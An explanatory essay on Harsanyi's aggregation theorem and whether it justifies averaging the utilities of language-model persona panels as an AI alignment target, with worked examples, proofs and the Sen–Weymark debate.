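# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem as a justification for averaging the utilities of simulated personas

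## Persona panels, utility functions and the argument for averaging

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955, is a result in welfare economics about combining individuals' preferences under risk into a single ranking for the group. If every individual maximises expected utility, the group ranking does so too, and the group ranking matches the members' preferences whenever they all agree, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Moral philosophers use the theorem to argue for the utilitarian claim that individual utilities should be added up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill and Sidgwick had taken this claim for granted.

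More recently, researchers have cited the theorem in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cite it as a reason to make a population's average utility the target of training. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite it as a reason to consider only weighted sums of utilities, but do not specify the weights.

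Alignment researchers need some rule of this kind because ordinary training already contains one. Developers typically show annotators two responses, record which one each annotator prefers, and fit a single score that predicts the choices, which also settles disagreements between annotators. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited data and a flexible enough score, the usual fit ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking can differ sharply from a ranking by average utility. In an example adapted from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of people value an option 1 unit more than the alternative and 30% value it 10 units less. The average difference is −2.3 units, so averaging rejects the option. But under the standard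 model of noisy choice, the mild supporters pick the option about 73% of the time and the opponents almost never do, so about 51% of the recorded choices favour it, and the fitted score does too.

### Building a persona panel

To average people's utilities, a researcher must know each person's, and asking thousands of real people thousands of questions is expensive. Some researchers therefore simulate people with personas. A persona is a language model prompted to answer as a described person. A persona panel is a set of personas, usually sampled to resemble a population, whose answers a researcher combines.

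Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, built a panel to simulate a citizens' assembly. They drew profiles from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, with each person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state of residence, and then randomly assigned each profile to the Democrats or the Republicans. In the prompt, they told the model that it was a person from the US with this profile and should take into account the biases and beliefs that go with it. Aouad and colleagues used more detailed data, basing each of their 200 personas on one real interviewee's answers to about 500 survey questions, which they summarised in the prompt.

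The questions use the forced-choice format of Mazeika and colleagues, in which the model reads two descriptions of the world and must answer only "A" or "B" to say which it would prefer. Their outcomes range from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty to an asteroid impact. They present each pair in both orders because models sometimes pick the same letter regardless of which outcome it labels.

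The simplest thing to do with the answers is to count them. The vote share of an outcome is the fraction of personas that choose it over one other outcome. The alternative is to fit a utility function to each persona, that is, a number for each outcome, such that larger gaps between numbers go with more lopsided choices. In the common Bradley–Terry model, a persona chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

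$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

so a gap of 1 corresponds to choosing $x$ 73% of the time and a gap of 3 to 95%.

### The mean-utility target

A mean-utility target is the unweighted average of the personas' utilities for each outcome, used to set what a model should learn to prefer. Suppose a town can afford one of three projects. The utilities are invented and scaled so that each persona's favourite project gets 1 and its least favourite gets 0.

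| Persona | Clinic | Park | Bus line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired nurse, 71 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Student, 20 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Delivery driver, 44 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

A model trained on this target should rank the clinic first, then the park, then the bus line. Vote shares give no ranking here. Two of the three personas choose the clinic over the park, two choose the park over the bus line, and two choose the bus line over the clinic, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Average utilities can't form a cycle because each option has a single average.

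However, the averages depend on exact utility values, which choices between sure outcomes don't determine. The nurse persona ranks the clinic above the park and the park above the bus line. Changing the park's utility from 0.4 to 0.9 would keep that order but raise the park's mean to 0.63, ahead of the clinic. As Mazeika and colleagues note, consistent preferences among sure outcomes determine a utility function only up to changes that keep the order. The Bradley–Terry fit uses an assumption about noise to set the exact values, whereas Harsanyi's theorem relies on preferences among gambles.

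### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Leaving home without an umbrella is a lottery between getting wet and staying dry. A sure outcome also counts as a lottery, one whose single outcome has probability 1. The expected-utility axioms are four conditions on how an agent ranks lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one as high as the other.
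- Transitivity: an agent that ranks one lottery at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, ranks the first at least as high as the third.
- Continuity: if an agent prefers a good lottery to a middling one and the middling one to a bad one, then some gamble between good and bad beats the middling lottery and some other gamble between them loses to it.
- Independence: an agent that prefers one lottery to another keeps that preference when both come with the same added chance of a third.

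Completeness requires an agent to be able to compare any two options, though it may find them equally good. The circle of majority votes above violates transitivity. Continuity rules out treating an outcome as so bad that an agent would refuse any chance of it, however small, in exchange for a modest gain. Under independence, if the nurse persona prefers the clinic to the park, it must also prefer a coin toss between the clinic and the bus line to one between the park and the bus line, because the bus line is equally likely in both.

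John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent satisfies the axioms exactly when some utility function $u$ represents its ranking by expected value. A lottery $L$ that gives outcomes $x_1,\dots,x_k$ with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$ then has the utility

$$U(L)=p_1u(x_1)+\dots+p_ku(x_k)$$

and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher $U$. This $u$ is the agent's von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility.

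### Measuring a vNM utility

The method measures a persona's utility for an outcome by finding a gamble that the persona considers equally good. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with fruit, but the town example works the same way. The nurse persona's best outcome, the clinic, has a utility of 1, and its worst, the bus line, has a utility of 0. The persona chooses between the park for certain and a gamble that gives the clinic with probability $p$ and the bus line otherwise. At $p=0.9$ it takes the gamble, and at $p=0.1$ it takes the park. At some value of $p$ in between, it finds the two equally good, and that value is the park's utility. The table's 0.4 means that the nurse persona finds the park exactly as good as a 40% chance of the clinic with a 60% chance of the bus line.

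The expected value of these numbers gives the utility of further gambles. In a coin toss between the park and the clinic, the axioms allow replacing the park with the equally good gamble, which makes the total chance of the clinic $0.5\times0.4+0.5\times1=0.7$. The toss therefore has a utility of 0.7, the average of 0.4 and 1. The scale also extends past its endpoints. If the persona prefers a full hospital to the clinic, and finds the clinic as good as an even chance of the hospital or the bus line, the hospital has a utility of 2.

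The values of 1 for the clinic and 0 for the bus line were arbitrary. Setting them to 70 and 20 would put the park at 40 and predict exactly the same choices. In general, if $u$ represents an agent's ranking of lotteries, so does $a\,u+b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. On every such scale, the park lies 40% of the way up from the bus line to the clinic. The zero point and the size of the unit differ between scales, and we can't determine either from the persona's choices.

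Changing the zero or unit of a utility scale is harmless for a single agent, but it can affect an average across agents. Adding a constant to one persona's utilities shifts every project's mean by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Stretching one persona's unit can change the ranking. If the student's utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 10, with the clinic at 7 and the bus line at 10, the means become 2.67 for the clinic, 0.47 for the park and 3.40 for the bus line. The bus line moves from last place to first, although no persona has changed its preference between any two lotteries.

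### The argument, step by step

The case for a mean-utility target runs as follows.

1. Each persona's ranking of lotteries satisfies the expected-utility axioms (the individual premise).
2. The aggregate ranking, which the trained model is to adopt, satisfies them too (the collective premise).
3. Wherever the personas agree about two lotteries, judged before the outcome is known, the aggregate follows them (the Pareto premise).
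4. Therefore the aggregate utility is a weighted sum $w_1u_1+\dots+w_nu_n$ of the personas' utilities, give or take a constant.
5. The personas' scales are comparable: one unit stands for the same size of gain on each.
6. The weights are equal.
7. The personas stand for people whose preferences ought to count.
8. Therefore a model should prefer outcomes with a higher mean utility across the panel.

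Harsanyi's theorem establishes the step to a weighted sum of utilities, and its proof mostly consists of swapping equally good lotteries for one another. Replacing an equally weighted sum with a mean is trivial, since dividing by the number of personas doesn't change any ranking. The rest of the argument, including the choice of equal weights, needs support from outside the mathematics.

The individual premise is an empirical claim about language models, which experimenters can check by offering personas lotteries and looking for violations. Asking a panel only about sure outcomes does not test continuity or independence, even if its answers look consistent.

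The collective and Pareto premises are ethical claims about how the aggregate ought to rank lotteries, so no experiment on a model could refute them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk read the Pareto premise as expressing individualism, the view that what is good overall depends only on what is good for individuals, with no separate interests of the state or the culture. Economists have disputed both the theorem's ethical meaning and its consequences for equality, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists work on each from the 1960s and 1970s onwards.

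Comparable scales are harder to classify. Judging that one person's gain is larger than another's requires an interpersonal comparison, which the theorem doesn't supply. A weight of 10 on a utility running from 0 to 1 has the same effect as a weight of 1 on a utility running from 0 to 10, so, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe, one can always choose the scales so that every weight is 1. "Equal weights" is therefore meaningless until something else fixes the units. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk fix them with a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. That principle is ethical, and it makes sense only if levels of well-being are comparable between people.

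Fitted utilities are measured in units of the noise in the answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the more decisively a persona answers, the more widely spaced its utilities are. Whether more decisive answers correspond to larger gains is a factual question about the model behind the personas. If they don't, the plain average gives decisive personas extra influence.

Once utilities are in comparable units, weighting them equally is an ethical choice, and the alignment papers mostly treat it as the default. Aouad and colleagues assume it by requiring the social ranking to treat users symmetrically. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, reach the average without using Harsanyi's theorem. Different sets of utilities can fit the same preference data, and they prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum plus a constant ranks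 responses the same way whichever set is the true one. Like Harsanyi's theorem, their result does not determine the weights. They support equal weights only by saying that unequal weights would need a strong justification and are rare in practice. This is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, but it does not prove that the weights should be equal.

The claim that the personas stand for people whose preferences ought to count is partly factual and partly ethical. A student persona never rides a bus, so its answers about bus service matter only as evidence of what actual students want. Whether a model prompted with a short profile provides that evidence is a factual question, to be checked against actual students. Whose preferences ought to count is an ethical question, and the choice of sample settles it before anyone computes an average. A panel drawn from the American Community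 Survey gives no weight to anyone living outside the United States, even if the model trained on it has users everywhere.

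## The theorem and its proof

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi 1955) derives a weighted sum of utilities from the individual, collective and Pareto premises. To apply the theorem to a persona panel, take a finite list of outcomes, every lottery over them, and $n$ personas. Persona $i$ has a vNM utility $u_i$ by the individual premise, and the aggregate has a vNM utility $W$ by the collective premise. Suppose also that whenever every persona is indifferent between two lotteries, the aggregate is too.

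Then there are weights $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and a constant $b$ such that, for every lottery $L$,

$$W(L)=a_1U_1(L)+\dots+a_nU_n(L)+b$$

where $U_i(L)$ is persona $i$'s expected utility from $L$. The converse is easy. If two lotteries give every persona the same expected utility, any weighted sum of those utilities is the same for both.

The condition about indifference, called Pareto indifference, covers only ties, so it is much weaker than a requirement to follow the personas wherever they agree. Each lottery's description includes its probabilities, so personas can disagree about how good an outcome is but not about how likely it is. The theorem also concerns one fixed set of preferences. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) discusses an objection by the economist Amartya Sen that the weights may depend on the utilities they multiply. If the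 nurse persona changed its mind about the park, the theorem would again guarantee weights for the aggregate, but they could be quite different.

### Versions of the Pareto premise

Pareto indifference permits some perverse aggregates. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives the example of an aggregate whose utility is minus the sum of everyone's utilities. This aggregate satisfies the condition because it is indifferent whenever everyone is, but it prefers whatever lowers the total. A single member can also have a negative weight. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) adopts Pareto indifference partly to allow for a case in which everyone but a sociopath is indifferent and the aggregate prefers the opposite of what the sociopath prefers. In a persona panel, a negative weight would mean training a model to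 work against one of the people it simulates.

Stronger versions of the premise restrict the signs of the weights. In the table, $L$ and $M$ are any two lotteries.

| Condition | If the members … | then the aggregate … | Weights that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | are all indifferent between $L$ and $M$ | is indifferent too | Any sign |
| Weak Pareto | all strictly prefer $L$ | strictly prefers $L$ | Non-negative and not all zero, if the members all strictly prefer some lottery to some other |
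| Semistrong Pareto | all rank $L$ at least as high as $M$ | ranks $L$ at least as high | Non-negative |
| Strong Pareto | all rank $L$ at least as high, and at least one strictly prefers it | strictly prefers $L$ (and is indifferent if all members are) | Positive |

The results for Pareto indifference, semistrong Pareto and strong Pareto come from the economist John Weymark. Pivato condenses them into a single theorem in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's 1955 article proved the theorem with Pareto indifference and suggested a strong version in a footnote, but he did not use a strong version in full until 1992.

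Weak Pareto is a special case because it doesn't constrain the aggregate in some panels. If two personas have exactly opposite preferences, they never both prefer one lottery to another, so any aggregate satisfies the condition. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gives a short proof that weak Pareto implies Pareto indifference once everyone shares a single strict preference. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to give an AI the goals that people would have on reflection.) Suppose everyone strictly prefers some lottery $G$ to some lottery $H$, and everyone is indifferent between $L$ and $M$. If we add a small chance of $G$ to $L$ and the same chance of $H$ to $M$, everyone strictly prefers the mixture containing $L$, so by weak Pareto the aggregate does too. This holds however small the added chance is, so by continuity the aggregate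 must rank $L$ at least as high as $M$. Swapping $G$ and $H$ gives the reverse ranking, so the aggregate is indifferent between $L$ and $M$. The first half of the argument also works if everyone merely ranks $L$ at least as high as $M$, which yields semistrong Pareto and therefore non-negative weights.

A weight of zero still lets the aggregate ignore a persona completely, even on matters that affect nobody else. Strong Pareto prevents this, and an argument for averaging needs that version. But it guarantees only that some set of positive weights fits. Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that the weights may not be unique, for instance when members have identical utilities. If two personas share the utility $u$ and the aggregate's utility is $2u$, weights of 1 and 1 fit, but so do 3 and −1.

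### A proof with two people and some fruit

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem for two people, Ann and Bob, by measuring aggregate utility with the same kind of gamble used to measure a person's utility. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut has a utility of 0. Ann's utility for an apple is $a$, and Bob's for a strawberry is $s$. On the aggregate scale, both getting bananas has a utility of 1, and both getting coconuts has a utility of 0. The problem is to find $x$, the aggregate utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

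1. Start with outcomes in which Bob gets a coconut. Ann finds an apple exactly as good as a gamble that gives her a banana with probability $a$ and a coconut otherwise. Bob gets his coconut either way, so he is indifferent too. By the Pareto premise, the aggregate is indifferent between the apple and the gamble. Let $w$ be the aggregate utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. The gamble gives that outcome with probability $a$ and coconuts for both otherwise, so its utility is $aw$. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob therefore also has utility $aw$.
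2. The same reasoning applies with Ann's coconut held fixed. If $v$ is the aggregate utility of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob has utility $sv$.
3. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut in both. Neither has any reason to prefer one toss, so by the Pareto premise the aggregate is indifferent between them.
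4. The toss in which they win together has an aggregate utility of $\tfrac12x+\tfrac12\cdot0$. The toss in which one wins and the other loses has a utility of $\tfrac12aw+\tfrac12sv$. These are equal, so

$$x=wa+vs$$

This is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities. Suppose $a$ is 0.8 and $s$ is 0.5, and the aggregate assigns 0.6 to the outcome where only Ann gets a banana and 0.4 to the outcome where only Bob gets one. The apple and strawberry together then have a utility of $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.5=0.68$. The two weights must add to 1 because the formula also has to give 1 when both people get bananas.

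Comparing the two coin tosses brings addition into the proof, because it makes a prize that Ann and Bob receive together equivalent to prizes they receive separately, and expected utility then adds up the separate prizes. Anyone who thinks it matters whether Ann and Bob win together or at each other's expense must reject this equivalence, even though neither of them prefers one toss to the other.

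### The assumption about recombining outcomes

The fruit proof relies on outcomes in which Ann's fruit changes while Bob's stays the same. Fruit can be given to each person separately, but many outcomes affect everyone at once. The town builds one project for all its residents, so it can't give the nurse a clinic and the driver a park. A 10% fall in global poverty can't happen for one persona and not for another.

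Harsanyi's own proof has the same limitation. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that it depends on an unstated assumption, roughly that individual outcomes can be freely recombined, which the philosopher Michael Resnik first pointed out in 1983 and Harsanyi made explicit only in 1992. d'Aspremont and Mongin state the assumption in terms of lotteries and call it Independent Prospects. It requires that, for every individual, there is a pair of lotteries between which everyone but that individual is indifferent.

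Opinions differ on how serious the gap was. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) call the original proof faulty, and Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, write that it contains a mistake. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find the assumption unobjectionable because ethical theory can consider situations that are merely logically possible. That defence is reasonable for a general theory of what is good, but it is weaker for a target that a researcher computes from a fixed list of public outcomes, because the list may omit situations the proof needs.

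The theorem is true without the assumption. d'Aspremont and Mongin credit Zoltan Domotor and Kim Border with showing this around 1980. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's view, the drawbacks of dropping the assumption are that the proof needs some unintuitive linear algebra and the weights may not be unique.

### A proof by linear algebra

With $m$ outcomes, a utility function is a row of $m$ numbers, one for each outcome, and a lottery is a row of $m$ probabilities. The lottery's expected utility is the dot product of the two rows, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Two rows are perpendicular if their dot product is zero. In these terms, the theorem is that if the aggregate is indifferent whenever every persona is, then $W$ is a linear combination of the personas' rows $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and a row of 1s, whose coefficient is the constant $b$.

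Hänni's proof, which draws on one by the economist Peter Hammond, takes five steps.

1. Split $W$ into two parts. One part is a combination of $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and the row of 1s. The other part, $r$, is perpendicular to all of those rows. Such a split always exists, and the theorem holds if $r$ is zero.
2. Take the lottery $M$ that gives every outcome the same probability, $1/m$. Form a new lottery $M'$ by adding a small multiple of $r$, so that $M'=M+\varepsilon r$. Since $r$ is perpendicular to the row of 1s, its entries add up to zero, and the new probabilities still add up to 1. A small enough $\varepsilon$ keeps all of them positive.
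3. Going from $M$ to $M'$ changes persona $i$'s expected utility by $\varepsilon(u_i\cdot r)$, which is zero. Every persona is therefore indifferent between the two lotteries.
4. By Pareto indifference, the aggregate is indifferent as well, so $W\cdot r=0$.
5. The part of $W$ that combines the other rows is perpendicular to $r$, so $W\cdot r$ equals $r\cdot r$, the sum of the squares of $r$'s entries. A sum of squares is zero only if every entry is zero. Therefore $r=0$.

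The term $r$ is the part of the aggregate utility that reflects no persona's preferences, and Pareto indifference forces it to be zero. The proof does not require one persona's outcome to change while another's stays fixed.

Peitler and Schlag prove the same result using the columns of the table, which shows more clearly when Pareto indifference has an effect. Suppose that for every persona, the utility of a fourth outcome equals the utility of the first plus that of the second minus that of the third. Every persona is then indifferent between an even chance of the first and second outcomes and an even chance of the third and fourth. The aggregate must be indifferent too, so its utilities satisfy the same equation. If no outcome depends on the others in this way, Pareto indifference doesn't constrain the aggregate. Every expected-utility ranking of the outcomes can then be represented by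 a weighted sum of the personas' utilities, though some of the weights may be negative.

Hänni uses semistrong Pareto and a geometric argument to show that the weights can be non-negative. The rows that one can build from the personas' utilities with non-negative weights, plus any constant, form a cone. If $W$ lies outside this cone, a flat surface separates the two, and the direction perpendicular to that surface describes a small shift in probabilities. Every persona ranks the shifted lottery at least as high as the original, but the aggregate ranks it lower, which violates semistrong Pareto.

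If the premise holds only approximately, so does the conclusion. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if an aggregate is nearly indifferent whenever all members are indifferent, its utility is close to a weighted sum of theirs.

### Why medians and minimums fail

A researcher might prefer the median of the personas' utilities to the mean because one persona whose utilities span a wide range can shift the mean a lot. Another might use the minimum to protect whichever persona does worst. The theorem shows what a researcher gives up by choosing such targets. The following example has three personas and four outcomes.

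| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Persona 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Persona 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

A lottery that gives A, B and C a one-in-three chance each has an expected utility of 1/3 for every persona, compared with 0.1 from D, so all three prefer the lottery. A model that maximises the expected mean also chooses the lottery. But a model that maximises the expected median or the expected minimum chooses D, because the median and the minimum are both 0 in each of the lottery's possible outcomes.

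Both targets satisfy the collective premise, since they give each outcome a number and rank lotteries by the expected value of that number, but they violate weak Pareto. Pareto indifference alone would not exclude them on these four outcomes. The median here equals 1/7 minus one seventh of the sum of the personas' utilities, so it is a weighted sum in which every persona has a weight of −1/7. If a fifth outcome, E, gave everyone a utility of 1/3, no weights of any sign could reproduce the median. Every persona would be indifferent between E and the lottery over A, B and C, but the expected median would be 1/3 for E and 0 for the lottery.

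A median target can avoid overruling a unanimous panel by doing the calculations in the other order, first finding each persona's expected utility and then taking the median. The lottery over A, B and C now gets 1/3 and beats D. This target always satisfies weak Pareto, because if every persona's expected utility goes up, the median goes up too. However, it breaks independence:

- Between sure outcomes, D beats A, since their medians are 0.1 and 0.
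- Now combine each of them with an even chance of B. The mixture of A and B gives the personas expected utilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with a median of 0.5.
- The mixture of D and B gives them 0.05, 0.55 and 0.05, with a median of 0.05. The mixture with A is now far better, although both mixtures contain the same chance of B.

Ranking lotteries by the lowest expected utility fails in a similar way. D ranks above A, with a lowest expected utility of 0.1 against 0. But when each is combined with a two-thirds chance of a coin toss between B and C, the mixture containing A ranks higher, at about 0.33 against 0.03.

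A model with such a target would make plans that it later abandons. Suppose a coin toss will either bring about B or let the model choose between A and D. Before the toss, the model ranks the plan to choose A above the plan to choose D, by 0.5 to 0.05. If the toss doesn't bring about B, the model compares A and D on their own and chooses D, even though it has no new information about either outcome.

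Another possible repair is to keep the expected median and add an exception for unanimous preferences. The discussion under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* considers such an exception and concludes that an agent with it violates the expected-utility axioms. In the example, the median ranks D above each of A, B and C. Independence then requires D to rank above any lottery over those three, but the exception ranks the lottery with equal chances of each above D.

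The same conflict affects some well-known rules for fair bargaining. The Nash bargaining solution selects the option with the highest product of the members' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose option A gives two people gains of 1 and 0, and option B gives them 0 and 1. Both products are zero. A coin toss between A and B gives each person an expected gain of 0.5, for a product of 0.25, so the rule ranks the toss strictly above both options. Peitler and Schlag show why this violates independence. Under independence, if the toss is better than A, then B must be better than A, and if the toss is better than B, then A must be better than B, which is a contradiction. They prove that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a related rule for two people, has the same problem.

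### When the weights are unique

For given utility scales, the theorem guarantees that weights exist, but not that they are unique. According to Mongin and Pivato, they are unique if and only if the utilities are algebraically independent, meaning that no persona's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. This amounts to the Independent Prospects condition, which Harsanyi used without stating. If persona 1 prefers one of two lotteries and every other persona is indifferent between them, the aggregate's utilities for those lotteries determine persona 1's weight. If no such pair exists, changing the other personas' weights can offset any change in persona 1's.

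With $m$ outcomes, each utility function is a row of $m$ numbers, and at most $m$ such rows can be linearly independent. Ignoring constants removes one dimension, the one spanned by the row of 1s, so at most $m-1$ utility functions can then be independent. The weights are therefore never unique in a panel of more than $m-1$ personas. The 200 personas of Aouad and colleagues would need at least 201 outcomes for unique weights to be possible, and if two personas had the same utilities, the weights would not be unique however many outcomes there were.

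The town has three projects and three personas, one persona too many. The utilities in that example were:

| Persona | Clinic | Park | Bus line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired nurse | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Student | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Delivery driver | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Nurse + 2 × student + 2 × driver | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Nurse + student + driver | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Half the nurse's utility + 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

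The nurse's utility plus twice the student's and twice the driver's gives the same total for every project, so adding any multiple of the weights 1, 2 and 2 to an existing set of weights leaves the ranking unchanged. Subtracting half of them from equal weights of 1, 1 and 1 leaves a weight of one half for the nurse and zero for the other two. The plain average of the three personas' utilities therefore ranks all lotteries over the three projects exactly as the nurse's personal preferences do.

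A given set of weights still produces only one ranking, so the mean is well defined, but the weights can't be recovered from the ranking. A researcher who compares a trained model with the mean-utility target on these three projects can't tell whether the model averages the panel or copies the nurse. The difference appears only with new outcomes. Suppose the town considers a library, with a utility of 0 for the nurse and 1 for both the student and the driver. Its equal-weight total of 2 puts it ahead of the clinic, but under the nurse's preferences it ties with the bus line for last place. Adding the library makes the three utilities independent, so the weights become unique.

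With weights of 1, 2 and 2 for the nurse, the student and the driver, the total is 2.4 for every lottery. If one lottery were at least as good as another for every persona and strictly better for one, its total would be higher. The personas therefore never agree in this way, and even strong Pareto excludes nothing. Weights of 1, 3 and 2 reproduce the student's ranking, and weights of 1, 2 and 3 reproduce the driver's. Positive weights can also reproduce any other expected-utility ranking of the projects, including a ranking by expected median. The theorem restricts an aggregate only where the members agree about something, so it may impose no restrictions when a panel has many conflicting personas and few outcomes.

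## Whether the summed numbers measure how well people fare

The theorem yields a weighted sum of the members' vNM utilities, while utilitarians want a sum of well-being, meaning how good people's lives are for them. The two sums could differ, because a vNM utility only describes how someone chooses among lotteries. The nurse persona's choices among lotteries gave the park a utility of 0.4, but they don't show whether the park would bring an actual nurse 40% of the benefit that the clinic would.

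Sen made this into an objection to Harsanyi in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976). He agreed that vNM values matter for predicting choices under uncertainty, but saw no obligation to use them whenever one discusses welfare. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) traces how he strengthened the objection. In 1977 Sen wrote that the theorem yields "only linearity", and in 1986 that Harsanyi had no independent concept of individual utility that could be summed to give social welfare. One can accept the proof and all three premises and still raise this objection, which is separate from Sen's complaint about how the weights are fixed.

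### The square-root example

Suppose for now that we can measure well-being in units comparable between people, and that everyone's vNM utility is the square root of their well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use this case to compare two people at 5 each with one person at 10 and the other at 0. The last row of the table is an addition to their example.

| Outcome | Total well-being | Total utility |
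|---|---|---|
| Both at 5 | 10 | 2.24 + 2.24 = 4.47 |
| One at 10, the other at 0 | 10 | 3.16 + 0 = 3.16 |
| Both at 2.5 | 5 | 1.58 + 1.58 = 3.16 |

A utilitarian is indifferent between the first two outcomes and ranks the third well below them. The sum of utilities is highest for the first outcome and equal for the other two, so by this measure removing the inequality makes up for losing half of the total well-being. Ranking outcomes by this sum is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Raising one person's well-being from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum, the same as raising a better-off person's from 9 to 16.

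The same curve describes how people feel about risk. An even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 1.58, so each person would accept 2.5 for certain in its place. If utility were the square of well-being, people would seek out gambles, and the aggregate would be higher with one person at 10 and the other at 0 than with both at 5, by 100 to 50. If utility rose in a straight line with well-being, as utilitarianism requires, people would be neutral about risk, and inequality would not affect the aggregate. Harsanyi's premises allow all three cases. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk put it, the theorem ties the right attitude to risk in well-being to the right attitude to inequality in well-being, but leaves open what that attitude is.

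The nurse persona's answers can't show which curve is correct. With a straight line, a utility of 0.4 for the park means the park is 40% of the way up from the bus line to the clinic in well-being. With the square root, the park is 16% of the way up, and the nurse is cautious about gambles. With the square, it is 63% of the way up, and the nurse likes gambles. The nurse makes the same choices among lotteries over the three projects in all three cases, so asking about more such lotteries wouldn't show which case is true.

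### Weymark's version

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991), Weymark stated the objection without mentioning well-being. The expected-utility axioms are conditions on a ranking of lotteries, and many sets of numbers describe the same ranking. If Ann's and Bob's expected utilities are never negative, squaring them leaves each person's ranking unchanged. Suppose the aggregate is $U_A+U_B$. If we instead describe each person by $V=U^2$, the same aggregate becomes $\sqrt{V_A}+\sqrt{V_B}$, which isn't a sum of the numbers that describe Ann and Bob. Weymark concluded that the aggregate's linearity has no significance, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of description.

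If we square the utilities, we can no longer find a lottery's value by averaging the values of its prizes. A coin toss between prizes with utilities of 0 and 1 has an expected utility of 0.5, the average of the two. Squaring leaves the prizes at 0 and 1 but moves the toss to 0.25. Only the vNM scale allows this averaging. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still did not find that it gave a compelling ethical reason to use the vNM scale.

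Risse later defended the scale with a different argument. In *Preference Aggregation after Harsanyi*, Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2008) accept that mathematically a utility function only represents a preference ranking, but they argue that someone making a decision starts from probabilities and utilities and forms preferences from them. If they are right, the squared scale describes Ann less well than the vNM scale does. That answers Weymark's charge of arbitrariness, but only partly answers Sen's objection, since the utilities Ann uses to weigh up a gamble may already include her dislike of risk.

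### Harsanyi's own answer

Harsanyi replied in 1977 that Sen was a utilitarian in disguise. Anyone who accepts the theorem's premises will choose policies by a weighted sum of vNM utilities, and Harsanyi thought Sen was proposing to do exactly that while refusing to call the numbers welfare. Greaves quotes the exchange in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* and calls Harsanyi's response a non-reply.

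Two people who accept the theorem's premises and the same weights, and who take their numbers from choices among lotteries, will rank every policy the same way even if they disagree about whether those numbers measure well-being. The disagreement matters when the numbers come from another source. If a hospital scores its patients' quality of life with a questionnaire and adds up the scores, the theorem does not support that sum unless the scores happen to be an increasing linear function of von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility.

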